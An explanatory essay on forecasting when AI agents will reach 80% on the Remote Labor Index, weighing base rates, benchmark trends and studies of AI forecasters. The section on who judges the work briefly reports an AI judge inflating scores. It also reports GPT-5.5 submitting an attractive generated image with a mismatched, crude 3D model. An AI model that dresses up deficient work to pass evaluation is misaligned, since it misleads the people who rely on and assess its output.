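The change in conditions matters less for this question than it seems, because an agent can reach 80% with any budget and any software. But a single improvement in conditions cannot be repeated every year, so a forecaster should check how much of the growth it could explain. If the October 2025 agents would have scored 8% under the new conditions, the trend would reach 80% around October 2027. The trend would miss the deadline only if those agents would have scored at least about 12%, nearly five times their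 actual score.

Who judges the work matters more. The Center for AI Safety uses human judges and tested whether an AI judge could replace them. It tuned the AI judge on four earlier models until its scores matched the human ones. The AI judge then scored two newer models at 17.9% and 18.8%, while people scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%. One reason is that catching bad work can require opening it in professional software. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, and submitted it with a crude 3D model that did not match.

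If an AI judge had produced the 41.3% and inflated the score by as much, people would have given Fable 5.2 only about 14% to 18%, and the trend would not reach 80% until about mid-2028. So before using the trend, a forecaster should confirm that people judged both scores, and write the question so that only human judgements count.

### Slower classes

She should also consider classes that suggest slower progress. One is the four benchmarks measured in percentages from the survey of 2025 forecasts that Epoch AI scored. The survey's organisers chose them before anyone knew the results, which makes them a fairer class than the benchmarks people happen to remember. For the Remote Labor Index to reach 80% by the end of 2027, its odds would need to grow about 4.6-fold a year.

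| Benchmark | Start | End of 2025 | Growth in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 82% | 8.5 times |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 72.6% | 8.2 times |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40.7% | 2.2 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 80.9% | 1.7 times |

The odds grew fast enough on two of the four benchmarks, which gives a base rate of 50%. FrontierMath's odds then grew about 23-fold in the first nine months of 2026, but adding that result without also looking up the other three would bias the count.

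Tests that resemble ordinary jobs suggest even slower progress. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models met 65% of the grading criteria on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including Fable 5.2, and none reached the standard expected of an employee. Nobody has published how often AI goes from this level to professional quality within about a year, so the 25% used below is a guess.

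This class fits the question only loosely. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so agents could score highly without being able to do a whole job. Agents could therefore reach 80% and still fail as employees.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on text-based work tasks. They found that AI mostly improved gradually across many tasks instead of jumping abruptly on a few. This doesn't by itself support a slower forecast, because gradual progress can be fast. A constant rise in log-odds is gradual, and it would take the index from 41% to 80% in seven months.

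Electricity bears on how soon businesses will adopt AI, so it is not on the list.

### How much the weights matter

The forecast also needs a probability based on the index's own trend. The index could rise at half its recent speed and still reach 80% by the end of 2027. But the judges may not always rate even excellent work as equal to the professional's, so the highest achievable score may be well below 100%. Given that and the doubts about comparability, a probability of 85% seems reasonable. The table shows how the combined base rate depends on the weights.

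| Weight on the index's trend (85%) | Weight on the four benchmarks (50%) | Weight on job-like tests (25%) | Combined base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 25% | 10% | 70% |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 59% |
| One-third | One-third | One-third | 53% |
| 10% | 25% | 65% | 37% |

We prefer the second row. The index's own trend is the most relevant class, but it rests on one test whose conditions changed. The four benchmarks provide a fair but small count. The job-like tests measure something harder than the index does.

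Several facts are already counted and should not count again as specific evidence. The jump from 15.8% to 41.3% is part of the trend, and Fable 5.2's failure to meet Epoch AI's employee standard is included in the job-like class. The table lists three facts that the classes leave out, with rough estimates of how likely each would be.

| Evidence | If 80% is coming | If it is not | Likelihood ratio |
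|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 barely beat the earlier Opus 5.5 on some other benchmarks | 60% | 75% | 0.8 |
| In mid-2026, agents still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music | 60% | 75% | 0.8 |
| Fable 5.2 costs less to run than Fable 5.1, so a fixed budget buys more work | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |

In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the uneven gains but calls the result on the Remote Labor Index large and important. Uneven gains are slightly more likely if some of the jump came from something specific to this test. The jobs that agents could not do matter because a score of 80% allows only 48 failures.

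The three likelihood ratios multiply to 0.77, which lowers the forecast from 59% to 53%. A forecaster who halves her adjustments would end at 56%. The specific evidence would then have changed her forecast by three points, while the choice of weights could have changed it by more than 30. On this question, she would gain more from checking the scores and looking for more benchmarks to count than from refining the likelihood ratios.

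She can also check the trend at the end of March 2027, when the best score will be about 70% if the trend holds. A score below about 56% would mean that progress had fallen to less than half its earlier speed, too slow to reach 80% in time. But this is a fair test only if people have judged a major new model by that date.

### Testing the procedure on AI systems

Researchers can give an AI system the same questions many times with different instructions, which they can't do with a person. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models from 2024 the same 100 yes-or-no questions with 38 different prompts. One prompt simply asked for a probability, and each of the others added an instruction. The average Brier score for each model was between 0.21 and 0.23. The table shows how some of the added instructions changed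 the score, with negative numbers for improvements.

| Added instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would happen | −0.014 |
| Start from how often similar events have happened, then adjust | −0.011 |
| Consider several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

The small gains from thinking about base rates were statistically significant in a simple test that treated every forecast as separate evidence, but not in the main test, which allowed for the fact that forecasts on the same question tend to succeed or fail together. The harm from Bayesian reasoning was significant in both tests. In a second study with six models, a prompt written by superforecasters that asked the model to estimate odds under various conditions also made the forecasts worse, by 0.023. Combining the base-rate instruction with step-by-step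 reasoning made no difference.

The Bayesian prompt also pushed the models' forecasts further from 50%, to an average distance of 20 points, compared with 13 under the plain request. The prompts supplied the question but no news about it, so any evidence the models weighed had to be recalled from training or made up, which may be why the Bayesian prompt did harm. A person who fills in a table of likelihood ratios from imagination runs the same risk. The experiment therefore gives some support to looking up base rates first, and suggests that a forecaster with no real evidence should skip the likelihood ratios and keep to the base rate.

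In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) collected 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a news article. They asked each language model for a forecast with and without the article, then compared the change with how far the human forecasters on Metaculus had moved over the same period. The models often moved in the right direction but not nearly far enough. They were small and much weaker than the best models available. The comparison may also be unfair to them, because the people had seen all the news of the period, not just one article.

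Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, let models search for the news themselves. They replayed 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket, stopping at several dates in each event's history and allowing 12 models to read only articles published by then. Doing research improved the Brier scores of all 12 models, and their average score fell from 0.670 over the early dates of each event to 0.606 over the final third of the dates. The scores of models that could not do research did not improve as the events unfolded. Every model still did worse than the market price, which scored 0.498 against 0.546 for the best model. Most of the questions had more than two possible answers, so these scores are not comparable with those above.

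In another version of the test, each model kept a notebook of its current view, evidence and open questions, and read it before the next forecast. The notebook cut the typical cost of research by about a quarter but improved the scores of only six of the 12 models. Notes save a forecaster from repeating her research, but they may also make her slower to change her mind, which is a reason to record what would reverse a forecast as well as what supports it.

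### AI forecasters and top humans

Forecasting systems built on these models are now about as accurate as the best people on standard questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference between AI systems and superforecasters on its ForecastBench test. In late August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. They finished first and second when it ended in September, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

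De Neufville, a forecaster who has worked with one of the companies building these systems, cautions that such contests are more like exhibition matches than strict comparisons. A year earlier he doubted that AI could compete, but he now thinks its main advantage is that it can base almost every part of a forecast on past frequencies, doing in half an hour research that would take him a week. It still makes mistakes that people make, such as misapplying probability and relying too much on its own reasoning.

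Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised systems, which may partly explain why the models that Ye and colleagues tested did worse than the market. He also reports that about a year ago AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. Forecasting researchers told him it was probably still behind the best superforecasters on these questions. Assigning a likelihood ratio takes a similar skill, because the forecaster has to imagine what she would see if the event were not going to happen. A person using an AI system for this procedure might therefore trust it more to find base rates than to judge how far a piece of evidence should move the forecast.

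AI progress is another weak spot. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, and it did so in September. Some experts he spoke to doubt that forecasters have a real problem with AI progress, and one surprise at 5% would prove little. But the misses have mostly been in the same direction, so an AI system's low forecast for the Remote Labor Index may share earlier forecasters' bias. To check, a user can ask the system for its reference classes and weights, then decide whether she agrees with, for example, a weight of only 10% on the index's own trend.
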